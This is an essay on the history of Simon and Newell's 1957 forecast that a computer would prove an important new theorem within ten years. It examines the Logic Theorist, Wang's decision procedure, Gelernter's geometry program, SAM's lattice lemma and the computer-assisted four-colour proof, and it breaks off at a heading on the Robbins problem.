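# Simon and Newell's 1957 prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years

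## What did Simon and Newell predict, and why did they expect it?

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an American social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. He made the prediction jointly with Allen Newell, who worked at Carnegie and at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. With the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw, they had recently built the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in elementary logic and that some historians count as the first artificial intelligence program. Newell and Simon shared the 1975 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Writers on AI still quote their forecast, either as a warning about overconfidence or as a measure of machines' progress in mathematics.

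Simon spoke on 14 November in Pittsburgh, at a banquet during the twelfth national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research applies mathematics to running organisations, for example to decide how much stock to hold or which job to schedule first. The journal *Operations Research* printed the talk early in 1958, as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. In it, they explained that Simon had presented the paper but that they had developed its content together, and they cited as precedent the Genesis story in which the voice is Jacob's and the hands are Esau's.

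The talk contained four predictions, each with a ten-year limit. The second was that "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The other three were that a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Dreyfus (1965) quoted all four in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a philosopher's attack on the field, and looked forward to the tenth anniversary of the talk. That anniversary, 14 November 1967, is the deadline, though counting from publication would extend it into 1968.

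### The argument of the talk

Simon was addressing operations researchers, who solved well-structured problems for a living. In extracts reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist, he defined these as problems that people can state explicitly and in numbers, and then solve with known, feasible techniques. All other problems are ill-structured. The variables may be words rather than numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. The goal may be vague, as when somebody asks how good a school system is. Or the problem may be clear, but nobody has a workable algorithm (a fixed procedure that leads to the answer) for it. Simon thought most practical problems lacked one. He told his audience that operations research had had more to do with the production-scheduling clerk than with the vice-president.

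He then claimed that this was about to change, because research was uncovering how people solve ill-structured problems and computers could use the same methods. These methods were heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search towards likely solutions without guaranteeing one. For example, a chess player might look first at checks and captures. Both men got the idea from the mathematician George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* appeared in 1945. Newell had taken Pólya's classes at Stanford, and in a memoir of Newell (National Academy of Sciences, 2024), Simon wrote that the two found common ground quickly in 1952 partly because they shared this fascination.

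The opposite approach is a complete method, a search guaranteed to find a proof eventually if one exists, though it may take impossibly long. The simplest kind generates every valid proof in turn until it reaches the right one. Simon and Newell relied on heuristics because they believed such searches were hopeless in practice.

"Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans," Simon said in the talk. He spoke of machines in the world "that think, that learn, and that create", and said that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few", but he cited several examples of what computers could do. A program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen learned to tell a letter O from a letter A. One computer designed small electric motors, another played a fair game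 of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music in what he believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina. He described the Logic Theorist at most length. He said he was willing to make his predictions because of these developments and the speed of the research.

Theorem proving is an unusual ill-structured problem because its goal is clear and, as Simon remarked in the talk, a simple algorithm can check a finished proof. It counts as ill structured only because he had no practical algorithm for finding the proof. Success with theorems was therefore weak evidence that computers could handle problems with vaguer goals, such as setting sick-leave policies. This hardly matters for the prediction about mathematics, and the clear goal may even have helped, since a machine that can check its own proofs can search for them unaided. Simon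 (1973) later argued that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, and that many problems people treat as well structured are better regarded as ill structured.

### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

Newell, Shaw and Simon had begun with chess. In October 1955 they decided to try geometry, but soon switched to symbolic logic, which spared them from simulating diagrams, according to *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026). Moews and Shrager rebuilt and ran two early versions of the program. Before any computer could run the program, Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students played the parts of its components by hand. The first machine proof came in August 1956, on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer.

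The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica* (1910 to 1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The Logic Theorist dealt only with an elementary part near the beginning, where letters stand for whole sentences, which are combined using words such as "not", "or" and "implies". Whitehead and Russell start from five axioms, including "(A or A) implies A" and "B implies (A or B)". They define "A implies B" as shorthand for "not-A or B", so either can replace the other. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) compared the difficulty of such problems to that of high-school geometry.

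The program could use four rules. Substitution replaces a letter with any one expression everywhere the letter occurs. Replacement swaps a connective for its definition. Detachment derives "B" from "A" and "A implies B". Chaining derives "A implies C" from "A implies B" and "B implies C".

Two of these rules are enough to prove theorem 2.01 of *Principia*, "(A implies not-A) implies not-A", meaning that a sentence is false if it implies its own falsehood.

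1. Start from the axiom: (A or A) implies A.
2. Substitute not-A for A throughout: (not-A or not-A) implies not-A.
3. The bracket now has the form "not-A or B", with not-A in the place of B. By the definition it can be rewritten as "A implies not-A". The whole line becomes: (A implies not-A) implies not-A.

Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, an earlier solo paper of the same title, ran a 1963 version of the program and got this same proof, after one subproblem and two attempts at substitution. (Shrager's commentary explains the last line by a different law, that A implies "A or A". The printout records a replacement, though, and the definition of "implies" is what justifies it.)

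The program worked backward from its goal, the theorem to be proved, and looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that might be turned into it. To avoid trying them all, it described each expression roughly by the number of bracket levels, different letters, and places for letters on each side. It kept only those whose descriptions matched the goal's, about one in ten. It then compared each of these with the goal piece by piece to find the substitution needed. In the proof above, the right-hand side of the axiom is A and that of the goal is not-A, so A has to become not-A, which rules out most other substitutions without a trial.

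If substitution failed, the program looked for an easier problem to solve instead. For a goal B, it searched for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A, which is detachment run backwards. For a goal "A implies C", it searched for a known theorem "A implies B", which left "B implies C" to prove, or for a known theorem "B implies C", which left "A implies B". It added each new subproblem to a list and tried the same methods on it as on the original goal.

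Newell and colleagues traced how the program proved the theorem "A implies A". It first tried substitution, which found nothing suitable. Detachment then turned up "A implies (A implies A)", which would complete the proof if the program could prove A, but A is an arbitrary sentence, so this was a dead end. Finally, chaining produced the known theorem "A implies (A or A)", leaving "(A or A) implies A" to prove, which is an axiom. Such dead ends were as typical of the program as successes. After enough dead ends it gave up, and its makers wrote that there was "no guarantee that it will find a proof".

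### What it had achieved by the time of the talk

In the main experiment, the team gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia*, in order, and it proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45. The 1956 version had existed only on paper, and Simon's family and students had carried it out by hand. When Moews ran it on a computer, it proved 40 of the same 52 theorems, so the famous score looks sound.

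It is less clear how well the program's results supported a forecast about important theorems. Newell and colleagues compared the minutes it took with the "hundreds or even thousands of years" that the best exhaustive algorithm they had devised would need. That comparison lost its force when the logician Hao Wang wrote a faster program that used no heuristics. Newell and colleagues also noticed that the running time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step in a proof. The program's proofs had only a few steps, and an important theorem would usually need far more, so the prediction relied on future heuristics to limit this growth, which the existing ones had not done.

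The program also depended heavily on which theorems people gave it. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, but failed with only the axioms. When the experimenters added one earlier theorem, 2.03, as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. More theorems did not always help. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with every earlier theorem available, because the program explored so many dead ends, but about 15 minutes with just the axioms and one well-chosen theorem. Newell and colleagues took this sensitivity as a sign that the program resembled a human problem solver, and they may have been right. It also meant that the program benefited from the helpful order in which Whitehead and Russell had put their theorems.

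The program's closest approach to original mathematics was a proof of theorem 2.85 that was shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*. Shrager's solo paper counts it among the 38, but Moews and Shrager's list of the 52 theorems ends at 2.64, so the proof must have come from a separate run. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that the team submitted a paper to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author. The journal rejected it. That paper was very likely the working paper of 13 January 1958 on an "improvement in the proof of a theorem", which lists "L. T." as its first author, ahead of Newell, Shaw and Simon.

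Russell was kinder when Simon wrote to him about the program in 1956. He answered that he was delighted to learn that *Principia* "can now be done by machinery", and wished that he and Whitehead had known of this "before we wasted 10 years doing it by hand", as reprinted in *Bertrand Russell* (2015) on the blog Man Without Qualities. The Russell Archives' catalogue, in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 3086* (2004), dates the letter to 2 November 1956 and adds that he was ready to accept that "everything in deductive logic can be done by a machine". Simon wrote again in September 1957 and enclosed two more papers, listed in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 80426* (2011). Russell agreed in his reply, which the web page *Bertrand Russell Quotes* gives in part, that there were reasons for keeping such facts from schoolboys, who could hardly be expected to learn sums once they knew that machines did them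 better. It is hard to tell how far Russell was teasing. His letters were a courtesy from an author in his eighties, and nobody at the time suggested that the Logic Theorist had found an important new theorem, only a better proof of a minor old one.

### "Discover", "prove", "important", "new"

The prediction that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem seems to require the computer to come up with the statement as well as the proof. If discovering a theorem only meant finding its proof, the words "and prove" would add nothing, and people do not usually say that a mathematician who proves a colleague's conjecture has discovered it. But earlier in the same talk Simon had said the Logic Theorist could "discover proofs for mathematical theorems", and had likened it to a scientist "seeking the proof of a theorem". In that usage people supply the statement and the machine discovers the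 proof. If the prediction follows that usage, a computer that settled an old conjecture would fulfil it.

Dean and Naibo (2024), who open *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* with the prediction, distinguish conjecture discovery from proof discovery. Conjecture discovery is coming up with a statement worth proving, and proof discovery is settling whether a given statement follows from the axioms. They regard proof discovery as fundamentally harder because it typically requires an unbounded search. Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, a survey of what programs had added to mathematics, interprets the prediction as requiring both.

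This leaves two ways of reading the prediction. On the strict reading, the computer must find the statement of the theorem and prove it, and mathematicians must judge the result new and important. People may write the program, supply axioms and definitions, and choose a branch of mathematics for it to work in, but they may not give it the statement. A program that prints thousands of true statements, from which a mathematician picks out the one that matters, technically passes, since mathematicians judge importance anyway, but many people would want to give the mathematician some credit for the discovery.

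On the weak reading, the computer need only find the first proof of an important statement, even if people posed the problem, translated it into the program's language and selected the axioms. But the more people help design the proof itself, the less sense it makes to say that the computer found it. The search for theorem 2.12 succeeded only with a one-line hint, so a person who supplies the right intermediate result may have supplied most of the proof.

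"New" is the easiest of the four words to interpret. It rules out the Logic Theorist's better proof of theorem 2.85, since the theorem was already in *Principia*. "Important" is much harder. Colton points out that anyone can define a new concept in number theory, but that it counts as a discovery only if something interesting follows from it. A result may be important because it has applications in its own field, because many other results depend on it, because it connects areas that had seemed unrelated, or because an ingenious step in its proof works for other problems too. Recognizing this importance can take decades, which is longer than the prediction's ten-year limit.

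Simon didn't specify a test for the theorem prediction, or say who should judge whether it had come true and when. The predictions he made alongside it were clearer on this, since chess has a world championship and he at least mentioned critics for music.

A restatement soon loosened the wording further by leaving out "new". In a RAND paper of 16 September 1958, quoted by Dreyfus, Newell, Shaw and Simon say that they have predicted "in another place" that within ten years a computer will "discover and prove an important mathematical theorem". Stanford's archive holds a version from the following January as Newell and Simon (1959), *The Processes of Creative Thinking*. The omission was probably careless, as the passage only refers back to the talk, and Colton drops the same word while citing the original. Taken literally, though, the restated prediction would be satisfied by a computer that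 rediscovered a famous old theorem unaided. In the same passage, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that it would take "only moderate extrapolation" from what existing programs could do to reach the problem-solving power they needed.

### Bellman's objection

The first published attack came within months, from Richard Bellman, a mathematician respected among the talk's audience. In 1953 he had introduced dynamic programming, a method of solving a problem by solving smaller versions of it. Bellman (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, opened with advice to anyone who wished to become a prophet with honour in his own time and country. The advice, which he called the Principle of Optimism, was "Never make negative predictions."

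Bellman's jibe is fair to forecasters in general, but less fair to Simon, who gave a date by which his forecast could be checked. Bellman's objection to the vocabulary was stronger. He thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create "without a careful statement as to what is meant by these terms", and Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he saw mysticism in the practice.

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, sorted his complaints into three charges, that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each in turn. They conceded nothing about their vocabulary, writing that they had offered no special explanations because they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

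Their answer was bold, and it also affects how to read their prediction, though they did not say so. If "discover" keeps its human meaning too, a computer should be judged by the same standard as mathematicians, who get credit for discovering a theorem when they thought of it themselves. The answer therefore favours the strict reading, even though the one program they had to show could only search for proofs of theorems that people had given it.

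## What had computers proved by the deadline?

By November 1967 computers had proved several hundred theorems, nearly all of them old and easy. One new result came in 1966, when a program called SAM V derived an equation in algebra that settled a question a mathematician had left open in print the year before. This result is the best evidence that the prediction came true on time, but it was not an important theorem. The decade's other results were even further from fulfilling the prediction, though some were impressive.

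### Wang's program

Hao Wang wrote his programs in the summer of 1958 at an IBM laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems, and Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, reported that one of his programs proved all 52 in less than five minutes, or under half a minute not counting the time to read in the problems and print the proofs. Wang's program proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds, compared with 12 minutes for the Logic Theorist. It proved theorem 2.31, on which the Logic Theorist had stopped without a proof after 23 minutes, in about six seconds.

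The program used no rules of thumb. Wang wrote each problem as two lists with an arrow between them, meaning that if everything on the left is true, then at least one thing on the right is true. The program removed the connectives ("not", "or" and so on) one at a time by fixed rules until only single letters remained. For theorem 2.45, "not-(P or Q) implies not-P", it went like this:

1. not-(P or Q) → not-P
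2. → not-P, (P or Q). A "not" on the left disappears, and the rest of its formula moves to the right.
3. P → (P or Q). A "not" on the right disappears in the same way, and its P moves to the left.
4. P → P, Q. An "or" on the right becomes a comma.

P now appears on both sides of the arrow, so the theorem holds. Some rules split a problem into two, and then both must be proved. Every step removes a connective, so the procedure always ends. If no connectives remain and no letter appears on both sides, the program has found a counterexample. It can therefore decide whether any formula in this part of logic is a theorem.

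Wang complained that Newell, Shaw and Simon had made heuristics look good by comparing them with a particularly inefficient exhaustive method. He wrote that they had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". Dreyfus later called Wang's program the greatest achievement in mechanical theorem proving, and stressed that it used no heuristics.

But Wang had won on problems that suited his method. Logicians had known since 1936 that no procedure can decide every statement containing "all" and "some". Wang wanted to postpone heuristics until researchers reached problems with no efficient general method, and he gave number theory as an example. Any important theorem was likely to be among those problems, so he and Simon disagreed less about the prediction than Wang's remark about the butcher's knife suggests.

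Wang did make some progress with the harder logic. Another of his programs proved 139 of the 158 theorems in the chapters of *Principia* that use "all" and "some", and by November 1959 an improved version proved all 158 in about four minutes. To his surprise, they all belonged to a simple part of that logic that has a decision method. In July 1960, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, he told an audience that the results were "slight so far, but better than I expected". By then IBM's Stretch computer had worked through 376 *Principia* theorems in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours putting them into code.

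All of these theorems came from a book. Wang also tried having a computer generate its own, as a strict reading of the prediction requires. This program assembled statements of elementary logic from the basic symbols, tested about 14,000 of them in an hour, and stored about 1,000 as theorems worth keeping. Wang called the result disappointing because the program's crude tests for triviality threw out too few statements. He suggested that a "deep" theorem might be a short statement that has only long proofs, but he had no reliable way for a machine to identify theorems that would matter to mathematicians. He expected computers to become useful sooner by checking proofs and filling in their gaps than by finding new theorems.

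### Gelernter's geometry program

Herbert Gelernter of IBM stayed with heuristics and applied them to school geometry, which the makers of the Logic Theorist had dropped. His program worked backward from the theorem and discarded any intermediate step that was false in a diagram of the figure. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long and angry reply to Dreyfus, that by 1958 the program was proving theorems with a facility that some high-school students could envy.

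Papert's example of a typical problem concerns a trapezoid, a four-sided figure with two parallel sides. The theorem is that the line through the midpoints of the diagonals, extended until it meets another side, cuts that side in half. Let the trapezoid be ABCD, with BC parallel to AD, and let E be the midpoint of AC and F the midpoint of BD. Papert gave his readers the hint of drawing a line from C through F to meet AD at K. The triangles BCF and DKF are then congruent, so F is also the midpoint of CK. In the triangle ACK, EF joins the midpoints of two sides, so it is parallel to the third side, which lies along AD, and therefore to BC. Since the line EF is parallel to BC and passes through the midpoint of AC, it must also pass through the midpoint of AB.

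This would be a respectable exercise for a good pupil, but Gelernter expected much more. In 1960, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he recalled that three years earlier most people had thought his geometry machine would not exist by then. He wrote that hardly any expert would now deny "that machines will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". They were not doing so in 1963. Number theory relies heavily on proof by induction, which involves showing that if a statement holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Wang had already noted that a program would first have to choose which formula to use the induction on. Dreyfus called Gelernter's forecast the first in the field that was short-term enough to have already failed.

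### The pons asinorum

The geometry program also got credit for a proof that it probably never produced. The pons asinorum is the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Schoolbooks usually prove it by drawing an extra line from the top of the triangle to the base. A neater proof takes the triangle ABC, where AB and AC are the equal sides, and compares it with the same triangle read as ACB. AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and the angle between them is A both times. Two sides and the angle between them agree, so the triangles are congruent, and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

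The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, reviewing an anthology of AI papers, wrote that Gelernter's program had discovered this proof and that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed it. Dreyfus used the review as evidence that people were overselling progress towards the theorem Simon had predicted. He answered that Pappus had published the proof around AD 300 and that the theorem it proved was trivial.

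Papert traced the story to the 1956 summer meeting on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. Marvin Minsky, later his colleague at MIT, had proposed some heuristic rules for proving theorems in geometry, and people tried them by hand on the pons asinorum before anyone had written a program. To their surprise, the rules led to the ABC and ACB proof. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested" became "a computer invented". According to Papert, Gelernter never mentions the theorem. Papert also accused Dreyfus of distorting Ashby by leaving out the sentence in which Ashby calls the proof "so simple that it can be written in about three lines".

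Ashby comes out of this worst, since he was wrong about both the novelty and the machine. Dreyfus was right about Pappus, and Papert concedes that the proof was "not entirely new". But Dreyfus repeated the attribution to Gelernter's program without checking it, and he called the pons asinorum the first theorem in Euclidean geometry, when it is Euclid's fifth proposition. Papert's charge of misquotation is half fair. The cut does hide that Ashby was admiring a short proof and not a difficult theorem. However, the fuller passage that Papert prints goes on to say that the proof settles "forever the question whether a machine can really produce something new". Dreyfus had left that out too, and it is far more extravagant than anything he quoted, so it is odd that Papert calls Ashby's claim "very mild". (Papert was not careful with quotation marks himself. He has Ashby calling the proof "bewilderingly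 simple", when Ashby's words were "bewilderingly ingenious yet so simple".)

None of this supports the prediction, because the theorem and the proof were both ancient and a person had done the work. But it does show that a few mechanical rules can lead to a proof their inventor did not foresee.

### SAM's lemma

The Applied Logic Corporation of Princeton developed the SAM (semi-automated mathematics) series of programs with money from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, hoping that a mathematician and a computer could together get results that neither could get alone. *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Easton and colleagues, 1967) describes the fifth program as it stood in September 1966. The user typed in axioms and watched a screen while a routine named AUTO-LOGIC derived consequences from them. The routine combined formulas into new ones, simplified old ones,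 and deleted those it could show to be trivial. The user could halt it, add or remove formulas, and start it again.

The lemma belongs to lattice theory. A lattice is a collection in which some things lie below others, and any two things have a join (the lowest thing above both) and a meet (the highest thing below both). For example, a flat plane, one point in it, and all the straight lines in the plane through that point form a lattice, in which a thing lies below whatever contains it. The meet of two different lines is the point, and their join is the plane. Mathematicians write *a* ∨ *b* for the join and *a* ∧ *b* for the meet, and call the bottom of the lattice 0 and the top 1.

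A complement of *a* is any element whose meet with *a* is 0 and whose join with *a* is 1. In the example, any two different lines are complements of each other, so an element can have many complements. The example is also a modular lattice, which means that whenever *r* lies below *y*, (*r* ∨ *z*) ∧ *y* equals *r* ∨ (*z* ∧ *y*).

In 1965 the mathematician Robert Bumcrot published a two-page paper on complements in modular lattices. He proved that if *a* ∨ *b* and *a* ∧ *b* have complements, then so do *a* and *b*. He also considered the case where *a* and *b* have exactly one complement each, *a*′ and *b*′. In that case, *a*′ ∧ *b*′ is a complement of *a* ∨ *b*, and *a*′ ∨ *b*′ is a complement of *a* ∧ *b*. He left open whether *a* ∨ *b* and *a* ∧ *b* could have other complements.

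They are, and SAM's lemma shows why. Netlib (1988), a software archive that keeps the lemma as a test problem, spells it out. Let *r* be any complement of *a* ∨ *b*, and *s* any complement of *a* ∧ *b*. Define

*x* = *r* ∨ (*s* ∧ *b*) and *y* = *r* ∨ (*s* ∧ *a*).

Here *x* is a complement of *a*, and *y* is a complement of *b*. The lemma is the equation *x* ∧ *y* = *r*. If *a* and *b* each have only one complement, *a*′ and *b*′, then *x* = *a*′ and *y* = *b*′ for every choice of *r*. So *r* must be *a*′ ∧ *b*′, and *a* ∨ *b* has only one complement. Swapping joins and meets throughout shows that *a* ∧ *b* also has only one complement.

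The lemma is easy to prove once someone has thought of it. Because *r* lies below *y*, the modular law gives *x* ∧ *y* = *r* ∨ (*s* ∧ *b* ∧ *y*). Since *y* is a complement of *b*, *b* ∧ *y* = 0, so *x* ∧ *y* = *r*.

Bennett and colleagues report that a mathematician who knew the program's workings intimately was guiding it through the elementary theory of modular lattices. This was presumably Francis Oglesby, a member of the project, since the theorem is credited to "Oglesby, SAM V". The immediate aim was to re-derive Bumcrot's published results, with some hope of attacking the open problem later. Long before that seemed likely, AUTO-LOGIC derived a crude form of the lemma, and somebody noticed that the answer to the open problem followed immediately from it. The mathematician had already made "a reasonable amount of prior effort" on the problem without seeing the key steps. Nobody had asked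 the program for that formula, and the program could not identify it as more important than the others on its list.

People did more than notice the lemma, though. In the proof that the report prints, they supplied the definitions of *x* and *y*, which come from Bumcrot's paper, and held back some axioms so that the program would work on the others first. The printed proof is a tidied version that the team guided more directly, with hindsight, but the lemma is still about the 430th formula in the program's numbering. In a later version of the program, which had the rules for reordering and regrouping terms built in, it is about the 40th.

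SAM's lemma fits the strict reading surprisingly well, because the computer produced both the statement and the proof, and the statement was new. The larger theorem fits the weak reading, since Bumcrot posed the question and the program supplied the step that answered it, although a person drew the conclusion. The team did not present the program as an independent discoverer. *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Guard and colleagues, 1968), which reports on the next version, contrasts the team's approach with attempts in which the computer works unaided, and describes the computer's basic role as assisting the mathematician.

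Both readings also require the theorem to be important, and the case for that is weak. The team called the result "important" in its 1967 report, but it was describing its own work, and in the same section it called the lemma a "rudimentary demonstration" of what people and machines could do together. The question came from a two-page paper, and the answer takes a few lines. The lemma became well known among people who build theorem provers because of how it was found, which doesn't show that it mattered to lattice theory. The team published it in a journal in 1969, after the deadline, but had found it a year before the deadline, so Simon could have claimed success if he had predicted only a new theorem.

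### Why progress slowed

Proof search gets harder very quickly as proofs get longer. If a program has ten possible moves at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five moves, which is manageable, but 10²⁰ sequences of twenty moves. A computer that tried a million sequences a second would need about three million years to try them all. Good heuristics help enormously but don't remove the problem. If they cut the choice from ten moves to two, the computer can try every twenty-move sequence in about a second, but at 67 moves there are again more than 10²⁰ sequences.

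Real proofs can be worse, because the number of possible moves may have no limit. To prove a statement by detachment, a program must first find a suitable premise, and Wang pointed out that this premise can be of any length or complexity. His own rules avoided this problem in elementary logic by using only pieces of the original statement. The problem returned with "all" and "some", because the program had to choose what to substitute for what. One theorem with three variables gave it 27 combinations to try, and on another the printer stopped for over two minutes while the machine searched. In the full logic, the number of possible substitutions is infinite.

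The SAM team faced the same growth. AUTO-LOGIC could "digress", making a formula more complicated for a while in the hope of simplifying it later, as mathematicians often do. Bennett and colleagues wrote in their 1968 report that most digressions did not help, though some were very fruitful, and that longer chains of them could use a great deal of time and storage, so the user had to set a limit.

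Dreyfus saw the same pattern in game playing, translation and theorem proving, with dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. He thought that people grasp what is essential in a problem, rather than just searching faster or more cleverly than programs, which have to proceed by trial and error. He argued that no one could program this ability into a digital computer, and that significant progress in such areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of machine, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

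Papert replied that Dreyfus had drawn this conclusion about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology". He objected that Dreyfus never asked how a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do on a task that was beyond those machines. He also complained that Dreyfus took problems Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs and treated them as obstacles for every possible program. The deadline had passed by January 1968, the date of Papert's draft, and Papert defended Simon's honesty but not the timetable.

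Dreyfus judged the ten-year forecast correctly, but Papert was right that the general limit did not follow from it. Papert's point about capacity, however, depends on how many choices a program must consider at each step. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time if there are ten choices at each step, but about ten steps further if there are two. Bigger machines therefore helped a program much more if it already had good ways of discarding useless moves.

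SAM's lemma gives some idea of what the combination could do. In 1988 a theorem prover called OTTER proved it in 223 seconds, according to the output that Netlib preserves. People gave OTTER the statement this time, but no mathematician guided the search as it ran. OTTER derived 20,182 formulas and kept only 300, discarding the rest because they added nothing to what it already had.

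## Did the four-colour proof or the Robbins proof fulfil it?

Neither proof satisfies the strict reading, because people had posed both problems decades earlier. The Robbins proof of 1996 comes close to satisfying the weak reading, because a program found it, and the main doubt is whether the theorem is important. The four-colour theorem is certainly important, but in Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof the computer only checked cases in an argument that people had designed.

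### Four colours

Four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in October 1852 while colouring the counties of England (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*).

Appel and Haken's proof follows the plan of a failed proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. If some maps need five colours, then one of them has the fewest countries, and four colours are enough for every smaller map. Kempe looked for small groups of countries, called configurations, that this smallest five-colour map could not contain. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, perhaps after swapping some colours. For example, a three-sided country is reducible because its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves the fourth free. The smallest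 five-colour map can't contain a reducible configuration, because the rest of the map could be coloured with four colours and that colouring could then be extended to the whole map.

A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. (It is enough to consider maps where exactly three countries meet at each corner.) An unavoidable set whose configurations are all reducible therefore proves the theorem, because the supposed map would have to contain a configuration it can't contain. Kempe's set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five sides. He was right that every map has one of these, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in Kempe's argument that a five-sided country is reducible. Kempe's successors had to replace the five-sided country with larger configurations.

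Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician, invented a way to prove that a set is unavoidable. Each country gets a charge of six minus its number of sides, and a formula of Euler's implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. Suppose that a map has no country with fewer than five sides, and that no five-sided country touches another five-sided country or a six-sided one. Each five-sided country then passes a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours, all of which have at least seven sides. The five-sided countries now have no charge, and the six-sided ones never had any. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it needs charge from six five-sided neighbours to rise above zero, but then two of those neighbours would touch. Larger countries start lower and also stay negative. The total would then be zero or less, but moving charge can't change it from 12, so no such map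 exists. Every map must therefore contain a country with fewer than five sides, two touching five-sided countries, or a five-sided country touching a six-sided one.

Checking whether a group of countries is reducible means working through the colourings of the countries around it. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four five-sided countries is reducible. The six countries around the diamond can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 do so after some colours are swapped. With 14 surrounding countries there are 199,291 colourings, so a computer was the obvious tool. Heesch's collaborator Karl Dürre was using one by 1965.

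### What the computer did

Haken and Appel, at the University of Illinois, began in 1972 with a program that searched for unavoidable sets. They later recalled that its approaches were often "far more clever than those we would have tried", and that in some respects it had "surpassed its creators". If that program had produced the final set, one could fairly have credited the computer with helping to find the proof. But late in 1975 they needed to change how charge moved around the map, which would have meant rewriting the program from scratch, so they carried out the final version of the procedure by hand.

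The four-colour proof had 487 rules for moving charge. Haken and Appel, with help from Haken's daughter Dorothea, examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries by hand. Computers tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility, using about 1,200 hours of machine time. Haken and Appel estimated that a person working full time would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand. If the computer had not shown a configuration to be reducible within a fixed time (90 minutes on one machine and 30 on a faster one), they abandoned it and found a replacement. The preprint of July 1976 listed 1,936 configurations, and the version published the next year had 1,482. They announced the result in a two-page note, *Every planar map is four colorable* (Appel and Haken, 1976), but the full proof came with a microfiche of 450 pages.

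In his survey *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, Beeson says the four-colour proof did not fulfil the prediction, because the computer only checked by calculation the cases to which mathematicians had reduced the problem. He is right about the final proof, but he leaves out the exploratory program from which Appel and Haken learned how to proceed. Even on the weak reading of the prediction, the computer must find the proof, and here people chose the strategy, the rules and the final set of configurations.

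The four-colour theorem was important enough to meet the prediction. The problem had been open for 124 years, and mathematicians have since found equivalent statements about the divisibility of whole numbers and the algebra of three-dimensional vectors. Many mathematicians still disliked the proof. Haken received polite applause when he presented it to a packed hall in Toronto in August 1976, and mathematicians told a reporter they worried that the printouts might contain an error. One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the proof didn't explain why the theorem was true and made it look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

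The part done by hand was harder to trust. Appel's daughter Laurel had found about 800 mistakes in its 700 pages, most of them typing errors. In 1994 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to work through the whole proof, gave up after a week, and spent a year making their own with the same general approach. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) describes their proof as simpler in several respects but still dependent on a computer. According to Wilson, it needs only 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge, and a computer checks both parts.

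In 2004 the French computer scientist Georges Gonthier checked a proof of the four-colour theorem with Coq, a proof assistant. An automated theorem prover such as OTTER searches for a proof, whereas a proof assistant mainly verifies each step of one that somebody supplies in a formal language. Gonthier supplied about 60,000 lines based on the 1990s proof, and Coq accepted them. This made the theorem about as certain as mathematics gets, but it gave no further reason to credit a computer with finding the proof.

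### The Robbins problem

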